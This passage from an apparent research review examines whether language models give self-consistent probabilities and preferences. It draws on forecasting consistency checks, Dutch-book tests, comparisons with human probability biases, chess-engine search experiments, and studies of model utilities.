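| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
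| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |

A model that always answers 50% passes the negation check because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, and the paraphrase check because its answers are identical. It also passes the expected evidence check because the average of 50% and 50% is 50%. It fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

On the news questions, the three rules that this strategy fails correlated best with accuracy. This may be because a forecaster that knows little and stays close to 50% will look consistent on the other rules without being accurate. The pattern is weaker on the site questions, where the conditional rules again had the highest correlations but the third rule did not.

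These correlations come from fewer than 15 forecasters, and several were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. The −0.36 for negation could easily be chance. With all ten rules combined, the correlation was 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The forecasters' error rates on part of MMLU, which has nothing to do with forecasting, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may come from better models doing better at everything.

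Consistency checks are still useful when outcomes are years away. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028. They could score GPT-4o on them without waiting for the outcomes, and found that it failed the negation check 49% of the time.

### Forcing a forecaster to obey one rule

The bettor's counter-price is a consistent forecast, so Paleka and colleagues tried using it to correct the model's forecasts. For each question, their program generated a related question, sent both to GPT-4o-mini, and returned the counter-price instead of the original forecast. They repeated the correction up to four times, either by applying it to the corrected forecaster or by adding another related question each time.

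The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds of correction for a single rule.

| | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Fails paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Fails "and" | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| Fails conditional | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Average violation, all ten rules | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
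| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing one rule doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. Their clearest evidence is that correcting for negation made the forecaster less accurate and less consistent overall. The other two corrections are weaker support because they slightly improved accuracy and consistency, as measured by the Brier score and the average violation.

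Enforcing a rule may not improve accuracy, partly because the correction doesn't depend on which forecast is better. If a forecaster gives 50% to a question and 60% to its negation, the correction changes these to 45% and 55%, even if the forecaster had good grounds for 50% and misread the negated question.

Moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set lowers their total squared error whatever happens, but it can raise the error on a single question. The guarantee about the total follows from a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Dragonevskiy (2026) extends in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. In the example, the total falls from 0.610 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.410 to 0.405 if it doesn't. But if the event happens, the squared error on the original question rises from 0.25 to about 0.30. Paleka and colleagues scored only the original questions, so their result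 does not contradict the theorem.

Mixing in the forecast for the negated question is risky if that forecast tends to be worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a newer forecaster based on GPT-5.1 did worse on negated questions, with a Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.152 on the original questions (lower is better).

There is also no reason to expect the correction to help with other rules, because it changes the forecasts for "A", "B" and "both A and B" separately, without coordinating the changes. Failures on "and" may have risen because GPT-4o-mini treated "not both" as "neither", though nobody has tested this explanation. The model would then have given "not both" too low a probability, and the correction would have pushed the probability of "both" too high.

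Prompting had a similar effect in the earlier tests by Fluri and colleagues. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and make the two probabilities add up to 1, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its Bayes' rule violations rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

Enforcing all ten rules at once would leave fewer loopholes, but each question would need 49 model calls, and every further round would multiply that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

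### Forecasters from 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasters do well on some of these checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on checks that an outcome is at least as probable as any outcome that implies it, and that mutually exclusive outcomes have compatible probabilities. These checks compare outcomes of the same event, so a model that forecasts all the outcomes together can make their probabilities consistent. It can't do this when it is asked about each outcome separately.

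Yuan and colleagues found large contradictions when they asked a forecaster related questions separately. The forecaster, GPT-5.1 (2025) with web search, answered 1,587 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench along with related questions written by Claude Opus 4.7. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 points. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the totals were off by about 47 points. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, so a few large misses count heavily.

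Averaging ten runs of each GPT-5.1 forecast reduced the squared violations by 76% for negation and 21% for sets of three or more outcomes. If the violations had been pure noise, averaging ten independent runs would have reduced them by 90%. This suggests that noise accounts for about 85% of the squared violations for negation but less than a quarter of those for the larger sets, so the model's failures to make three or more probabilities add up were mostly not due to chance.

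Checking one rule at a time can miss contradictions that only appear across many forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) searches for the best combination of bets against a whole set of forecasts. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked separately for the probability of each of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range.

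In one example, GPT-OSS-120B gave a 40.00% probability that a stock would fall slightly, 38.33% that it would rise slightly, and 81.67% that it would do one or the other. The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bets a third of a unit on each of the two outcomes and a third of a unit against the combination gains a third of the gap, or about 0.011 units, whatever the stock does.

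The prices stay fixed here, but Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at one unit to keep the profit finite. The resulting profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the forecast that has to move furthest. If the forecasts are 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, the profit is 0.05, because moving each forecast by five points is enough to make them consistent.

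Average inconsistency ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so at least one of Mistral's forecasts typically had to move by about 20 points. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, but both measures ranked the models in largely the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91). Even GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when Andrews and Sarkar added a news headline or asked about combinations of two stocks. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise its inconsistency tenfold.

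### Training for consistency

Next-token prediction never compares a model's answers to two different prompts. Dragonevskiy shows why this matters even for a model that predicts its training text perfectly. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, and 60% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 40% of those who deny it. The best prediction is a 60% probability of the claim after a formal prompt and 40% after an informal one. Both are correct predictions about text, so more training data of the same kind would not change them, but someone asking whether the claim is true gets a different answer depending on how formally they write.

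Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to reconcile the forecasts. It takes a group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and produces new forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The table compares this method with others, showing each one's changes from the original forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums to 100% | Violations of order |
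|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Same, without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Same, with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

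Yuan and colleagues argue that a forecaster can gain consistency without losing accuracy. The results support this, but they don't show that consistency made the forecasts more accurate. Removing the consistency penalty left accuracy about the same, as did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement, so the gain came mainly from the evidence in GPT-5.1's reasoning. GPT-5.1 did not see that reasoning when told to make its own forecasts consistent, which may be why they became perfectly consistent but less accurate.

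Dragonevskiy trained the forecasting models themselves, which were small (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), using an opponent that bets against their contradictions. The training reduced about a hundredfold the profit the opponent could make from contradictory probabilities for a claim and its negation, but in half the runs the models collapsed into uninformative answers, much like always predicting 50%. Adding a term that rewards calibration, meaning probabilities that match how often claims turn out to be true, prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy.

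The largest model still looked consistent, this time because it gave most claims a probability close to 0% or 100%. If a model gives a claim 100% and its negation 0%, the bettor has no guaranteed profit, even if the claim is false.

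## Are models' contradictory probabilities like people's?

People also give probabilities that cannot all be true. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Many participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

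Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, note that more than 80% of people made the error in some of Tversky and Kahneman's tests. The rate generally falls to 50% or less in studies that rule out misreadings of "and" or "probability", but the error doesn't disappear.

Contradictory probabilities are the strongest case against the label "no human analogue", because people clearly give them too. The question is whether people's errors go in the same direction as models'.

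### The pattern in people's errors

People's errors follow a regular pattern. Costello and Watts asked students for the probability of weather such as "cold", "windy", "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" on a random day in Ireland. They then combined the answers of 66 students into expressions that must equal zero if the answers obey the rules of probability. The table shows three of these expressions, on a scale where 100 means certain.

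| Expression | Surplus of positive terms | Average |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 25.4 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 48.7 |

Each positive term beyond the number of negative terms adds about 25 points. When there are equal numbers of positive and negative terms, the errors nearly cancel, even though the same students committed the conjunction fallacy in 46% of their judgments.

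Costello and Watts explain this as the result of noise in memory. Suppose someone judges how often it is windy by recalling past days, but misremembers each day with probability *d*, so that some calm days count as windy and some windy days as calm. For an event with probability *P*, the average judgment is (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*. When judgments are added and subtracted, the extra *d* in each cancels out only if as many judgments are added as subtracted. The results suggest that *d* is about 0.25.

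Noise can also explain the conjunction fallacy. A person's judgments vary around their averages, so the person will sometimes judge "cold and windy" more likely than "cold". Costello and Watts estimated *d* for each student and found that students with a higher *d* committed the fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57).

### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, account for the same averages without assuming faulty memory. Someone who recalls a single day and finds that it was windy would be rash to conclude that every day is windy. A more sensible judge combines the sample with a prior, an initial assumption about which probabilities are plausible. In their model, a person recalls or imagines *N* cases, finds that *S* of them fit the event, and gives the judgment

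(*S* + β) / (*N* + 2β)

The strength of the prior is β. It works like adding β imaginary cases in which the event happened and β in which it didn't, so it pulls every judgment towards 50%. On average, an event with probability *P* receives

*N*/(*N* + 2β) × *P* + β/(*N* + 2β)

With *N* = 10 and β = 1, a person judges an event with a probability of 20% to be 25% likely on average, and one with a probability of 80% to be 75% likely. Suppose A has a probability of 30% and "B and not A" has 20%, so "A or B" has 50%. The average judgments are 33.3%, 25% and 50%, so the second expression in the table averages 8.3 points (1/12) instead of zero. An expression with two surplus positive terms averages 16.7 points (1/6). To reproduce the 25 points that Costello and Watts found, *N* would have to be only twice β, or two mental samples if β is 1.

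The two theories predict the same averages for all these expressions, because β/(*N* + 2β) takes the place of *d*. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater tested 59 people on four expressions containing such probabilities. The noise theory predicts that all four average zero. The sampler predicts positive averages for a pair of rare, related events (icy and frosty) and negative ones for a common pair (normal and typical). Seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts, though the spread of people's individual answers did not clearly favour either theory.

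The sampler also predicts how much a person's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Ten samples vary more for an event with a 50% chance than for one with a 10% chance, so the judgments have standard deviations of about 13 and 8 points, respectively. A graph of variance against average judgment should therefore look like an upside-down U, and people's repeated judgments show this shape.

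### The same pattern in four language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for both patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece each leaving the EU by 2025. The models judged each event and each combination separately, and had to reply with only a number.

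All four models showed the human pattern. Expressions with balanced terms came out near zero, those with one extra positive term above zero, and those with two higher still. When Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times at a temperature of 1, the variance of the answers also followed an upside-down U. In each family, the larger model's expressions came out closer to zero and its answers varied less.

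This is good evidence that people and these models fail in the same direction, but weaker evidence that they fail for the same reason. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 50% to every question would produce the same pattern in the expressions, with deviations of 50 and 100 points. They reply that neither people nor models answer like that, but anything that pulls answers towards 50% by a fixed proportion will also produce the pattern.

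The upside-down U is also less distinctive than it looks, because answers on any scale with limits must vary somewhat less near both ends. Answers that average 2%, for example, cannot vary much, since none can fall below zero and only a few can be high.

### Do an event and its negation add up to 100%?

The sampler also makes a prediction that Zhu and Griffiths did not test. It raises the estimate for an unlikely event by as much as it lowers the estimate for the event's negation, so the two should add up to 100% on average. In the example with *N* = 10, 20% and 80% become 25% and 75%. With three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the adjustments no longer cancel. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) gives the general formula, and in this example the average total is 108%.

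People's judgments often fit both predictions. Tversky and Koehler (1994) report in *Support Theory* that people's probabilities for two complementary possibilities add up to 100%, while their probabilities for more than two add up to more than 100%. But in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) describe conditions in which people's totals fall below 100%. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* also calculates an average total of 91.6% from an earlier experiment in which people judged two complementary hypotheses.

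Automated forecasting checks usually report how far a model's totals are from 100%, but not whether they are too high or too low. Li, He and Li (2026) report both in *Beyond Calibration*. They used 160 short texts, each of which had to receive exactly one of three labels. For example, a statement could follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

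They tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with its reasoning turned off. They got Qwen's probabilities both by asking it to state a number and by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next token.

Exactly one of the three labels applies, so a coherent model's probabilities for "the label is X" must average 33.3% across the labels, and its probabilities for "the label is not X" must average 66.7%. The table shows how many percentage points the averages were above or below these values.

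| | X and not X together | "X" | "Not X" | "Y or Z" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Sampler, *N* = 10, β = 1 | 0 | +2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Jev | +5.4 | +4.7 | +0.7 | −4.3 |
| Qwen, stated probability | +5.4 | +0.9 | +4.6 | Not asked |
| Qwen, next-token probability | −26.4 | −9.5 | −16.9 | −23.2 |

All three sets of totals lean to one side of 100%. Jev gave both a statement and its negation more than 50% in 31 of the 480 pairs, and gave both less than 50% in one. Qwen's stated probabilities were both above 50% in 47 pairs and both below in 10. Its next-token probabilities leaned the other way, with both above 50% in 4 pairs and both below in 196.

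Jev still comes close to the human pattern in one respect. Its probabilities were too high for single labels and too low for "Y or Z" by nearly the same amount, as the sampler predicts, and those for the three labels added up to 114%. Jev departs from the sampler only when the question contains "not". The sampler treats "not X" and "Y or Z" alike because they describe the same event, but Jev gave "not X" about 5 points more. This difference could come from the wording rather than the logic of negation.

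Qwen's next-token probabilities don't resemble human judgments. They were too low for every kind of question, including single labels, where people and the sampler err upwards. Qwen's stated probabilities are a fairer comparison, because people also state theirs. These were off by only 5 points, less than the 8-point shortfall in the human experiment and in the opposite direction. The two methods erred in opposite directions with the same weights, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how researchers extract a probability.

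The errors in Qwen's stated probabilities also have an unusual pattern. About 70% of its answers were either 5% or 95%, so most pairs added up to almost exactly 100%, and those that didn't tended to miss by a lot. The sampler instead predicts many small misses in both directions.

### GPT-5 against 553 people

Few studies compare people and a model on identical questions. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) does, using a task that 553 Americans completed shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person judged how likely Donald Trump or Joe Biden was to win particular states and combinations of states. GPT-5 (2025) answered the same questions 553 times, each time role-playing someone with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

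People's probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state added up to totals that differed from 100% by an average of 25 points, while GPT-5's differed by 0.004 points. For the four possible combinations of winners in two states, people's totals were off by an average of 125 points, more than the 100 points that answering 50% to all four would have produced. GPT-5's were off by 0.1 points.

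The comparison favours GPT-5. The six questions about single states came first, and GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, so it could always see any earlier answer about the rival candidate. It also reasoned before answering, although it was told, like the participants, to give first impressions. The human figure measures only how far people's totals were from 100%, not whether they were above or below it, so the totals may still have averaged close to 100%.

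Models' probabilities can be much more consistent when the models see their earlier answers. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), a Gemma model's probabilities for an event and its negation almost always added up to one when both were in the same prompt and the model could reason first. The experiment introduced both changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

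The conjunction results are harder to attribute to memory, because most of the earlier answers would no longer have been visible by then. People rated a combination as more likely than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. They often rated it as more likely than both parts, which GPT-5 almost never did. GPT-5's errors were in the same direction as people's, but rarer and milder. When GPT-5 overrated "and" combinations in a run, it almost always underrated "or" combinations in the same run (a correlation of 0.97), while in people the two tendencies were unrelated.

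Models can also be more coherent than people in how they interpret probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) collected the percentages that 19 models assign to opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely". The models' paired percentages came closer to adding up to 100 than people's did.

### Potash's test of seven newer models

In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tested seven models from 2026 on the law of total probability, the rule behind the expected evidence check. Each model received a set of records and had to infer something that they didn't state. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a gazette, may be either careful or careless. From the records, the gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance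 must be the weighted average:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. He compared the model's direct answer with the average implied by its other answers, which he calls its decomposition. Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate noise from gaps that persist across wordings. Averaging over three wordings still leaves some noise, so the calculation subtracts a third of the noise variance from the average squared gap. In the table, the first column is in percentage points and the next three are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 points for probabilities near 50%. A positive lean means direct answers tended to be higher than the decomposition.

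| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap | Lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
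| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that differed from their own decompositions by less than 2 points on average. The persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero in GPT-6.1 Sol, where it was small, and in DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, where it came mostly from errors that varied from item to item rather than from a consistent bias in one direction.

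Variation between items is not in itself evidence against a human-like bias. If the hidden fact has two possible states, and every judgment follows the Bayesian Sampler, the expected gap works out as

2*d*(1 − 2*d*) × (P(event) − simple average of its probabilities in the two states)

where *d* is again β/(*N* + 2β). For the textile plant, with *N* = 10 and β = 1, the gap is about +0.9 points. It is positive when the likelier state also makes the event likelier, and negative when the likelier state makes the event less likely. The sampler therefore predicts gaps in both directions.

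But the models all answered the same questions, so if they shared this bias and had roughly similar beliefs about the items, they should lean the same way on average. Instead, Haiku and DeepSeek leaned one way and Gemini the other. The difference was largest on chains of linked claims whose probabilities the records gave only in words such as "usually". DeepSeek's direct answers there were 0.19 above its decompositions, and Gemini's were 0.32 below. These items were about whether several claims were all true, so DeepSeek's lean, but not Gemini's, could be a form of the conjunction fallacy.

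DeepSeek's errors also fit the sampler poorly. A pull towards 50% would affect nearly every item, but DeepSeek was almost exact on most items, with a median gap of 0.013, and consistently wrong on a few.

These results don't show directly whether models resemble people. No people took Potash's test, and the average leans are small and come from only 83 cases. The task was also very different from Zhu and Griffiths's. Potash's models could reason, and they could calculate the answers to many of his items from the records, whereas the earlier models had to give an immediate number for questions such as the chance of a foggy day. A person with a calculator might also stop showing the human pattern when asked about the textile plant. The differences between the two studies' results could therefore come from the questions, the reasoning or the newer models.

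Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and DeepSeek, which reasoned the most, came third. Hard questions might prompt longer reasoning and also cause larger gaps, so Potash compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning were about as coherent as the others, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13. He did not test the models with reasoning turned off, so the results don't show whether reasoning helps at all.

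A link between coherence and accuracy appears in both people and models. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the true probabilities, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022) reports a positive relationship in people, which earlier studies had generally failed to find.

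### Does a shared pattern mean a shared cause?

The models in Zhu and Griffiths's study may have learned the human pattern from human text. They could have learned a general habit of avoiding extreme answers, though they could hardly have copied the numbers, since few people write down the probability that a day will be foggy but not wet. They could also have learned a prior. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater estimated one for people from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur in British English and what percentages people attach to them. The best fit was a β of 0.27, which means that people talk about near-certain and near-impossible events more than about even chances. A model trained on the same language would be exposed to the same distribution.

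Zhu and Griffiths favour a computational explanation, in which a model predicting the next token in effect infers the event's underlying probability from the prompt and combines it with a prior, much as the sampler does. Their derivation assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which they concede may not strictly hold for tokens, and that the probability the model states is the one it has inferred. They conclude that the pattern is inherent in models that predict the next token. But all four models they tested were trained to predict the next token and learned from human text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the text.

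The smaller deviations in larger models are compatible with the computational explanation, because a larger *N* weakens the influence of the prior. They are equally compatible with the possibility that larger models encode more information about the events, so their estimates need not stay as close to 50%.

Both explanations could also be wrong. Post-training might teach an assistant to avoid confident forecasts, which would pull its answers towards the middle without any sampling, and without human bias in the text. Nobody has tested this by comparing these models before and after post-training. The variance of the answers doesn't identify the cause either. In the sampler, the limited number of mental samples causes both the pull towards 50% and the variation between repeated answers. In a language model, much of the variation comes from the temperature, which an experimenter can set to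 zero without changing what the model has learned.

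## Will more capable models be more consistent?

More computation should help if a model contradicts itself because it had too little to work out an answer, but a larger model trained in the same way may still have contradictions that come from the training objective. In the four-name table, for example, no amount of training on "Ann, then Bob" would have changed the scores in Bob's column.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

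*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how reliably 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. A model passed a family only if it answered all four questions correctly in all four runs.

The five best models got 96–98% of the questions right on a single try but passed only 86% of the question families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most families, 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

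If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only 61% of the families (0.97^16). The models did better than that because their errors clustered in certain families. But even in the families they failed, they must have got roughly four in five answers right, so they could do these tasks, but not every time.

The same is true of much weaker models. Kelly and colleagues also used a lenient score that gave credit for at least one success in repeated attempts. In a group of 12 models, lenient scores ranged from 98.5% to 100%, and strict scores from 18.6% to 92.4%. On these tasks, the better models differed from the weaker ones almost entirely in consistency.

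These figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. A model can also fail a family without contradicting itself, since the variants can have different right answers.

Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. If the model misreads the picture before it starts to reason, any extra reasoning will start from the same misreading, which could explain why it helped less with images.

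### A superhuman chess engine

Chess engines allow a cleaner test of the effect of computation, because researchers can change how many positions an engine searches without changing what it has learned. Fluri and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero in 2023. They compared its evaluation of a position before and after it played the move it rated best. The evaluation should barely change. The table shows how often it shifted by more than a given amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

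| Positions searched | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

Each doubling of the search removes roughly the same proportion of the remaining shifts, so they become rarer but never disappear. If the trend continued, reducing the rate from 6.5% to 1% would take about 35 times as much search.

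Random testing can also make an engine look more consistent than it is. Fluri and colleagues searched for boards that Leela evaluated differently after a rotation, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising positions. This search found evaluation shifts of more than 0.75 up to nine times as often as random sampling did.

Two equally strong engines can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, each adjusted to play about as well as Leela. One evaluated positions with a neural network and searched about 81,000 of them. The other used cruder rules written by experts but searched about 4.1 million positions. The version with the cruder rules was more consistent on three of the four checks. When limited to 81,000 positions, it lost most of this advantage, and on rotated boards it became much less consistent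 than the other version. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that search matters more for consistency than good evaluation does.

### Which failures shrink

Sensitivity to the order of answer options has shrunk the most, and the strongest models barely show it on easy exam questions. Padding a prompt mainly hurts small models, but typos still lower Claude Opus 4.5's score by a few points.

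On some tests, newer models give less contradictory probabilities, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5. But longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent, and the probabilities GPT-5.1 forecast for three or more outcomes were still far from adding up to 100%. Models are improving more slowly at handling negation, and even Claude Sonnet 5 often gives the same answer to a question and its negation.

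The reversal curse is the clearest case of a failure that size does not fix. Current models answer many reverse questions about real facts, but models trained on a fact in only one direction still score near zero when tested in the other direction. This is what one would expect if the training objective causes the failure.

### The sure-loss argument

A well-known argument suggests that capable agents will become coherent, because incoherent preferences leave an agent worse off. If this is right, more capable models could have stable goals, even though that may seem unlikely when a model's answers contradict one another.

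Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent to swap a drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, it will pay to swap the tea for juice, the juice for coffee, and the coffee for tea. It ends up with the drink it started with and is three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. It exploits contradictory preferences, much as a Dutch book exploits contradictory probabilities.

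An agent that cares about money therefore has a reason to get rid of the cycle. Once it does, its preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*. Its preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent. When the set of outcomes is finite, a utility function can represent preferences that are both transitive and complete by giving each outcome a number. An agent with such preferences behaves as if its only goal were to get the highest number it can.

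But the pressure to become coherent may be weak. Inconsistent preferences lead to a loss only if someone offers the right trades in the right order, which may rarely happen. Working out a consistent ranking of everything also takes effort, which could outweigh the occasional loss.

An agent can also avoid the loss without changing its preferences, by refusing anything it likes less than something it has already given up. It would then swap tea for juice but refuse the coffee, because it has given up tea and prefers tea to coffee. It ends up one cent poorer with a drink it prefers to its first one, although its preferences still form a cycle. The same rule protects an agent that has no ranking between some options, so avoiding sure losses doesn't require complete preferences either.

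A language model that loses money in a conversation has the same weights afterwards, so it learns nothing from the loss unless developers train on it. When Dragonevskiy trained forecasters on losses of this kind, half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers, which avoid the losses without reflecting better beliefs.

### Do models have coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for coherent preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

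They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*):

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. If a model's choices had no underlying order, no set of utilities would predict them well.

The utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller models. Preference cycles like the one with the drinks were also rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest ones. If the preferences were random, a quarter of triples would form a cycle. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

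This is good evidence of a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a model has a goal. A model that chose whichever outcome sounded more pleasant would have almost no cycles, because pleasantness is a single scale. Combining the answers from the two orders also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would contradict itself on every pair, but the method would record it as indifferent.

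In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the values models express depend heavily on how the question is asked. They put opinion questions from international surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024). Reversing the answer scale, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

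They found similar shifts when models chose between job applicants. The two cover letters in each pair were versions of the same original, rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as before. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

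Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked outright, and argue that its forced choices reveal that it does. Neither format is clearly right. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer, but forcing a choice can also turn a negligible preference into a ranking.

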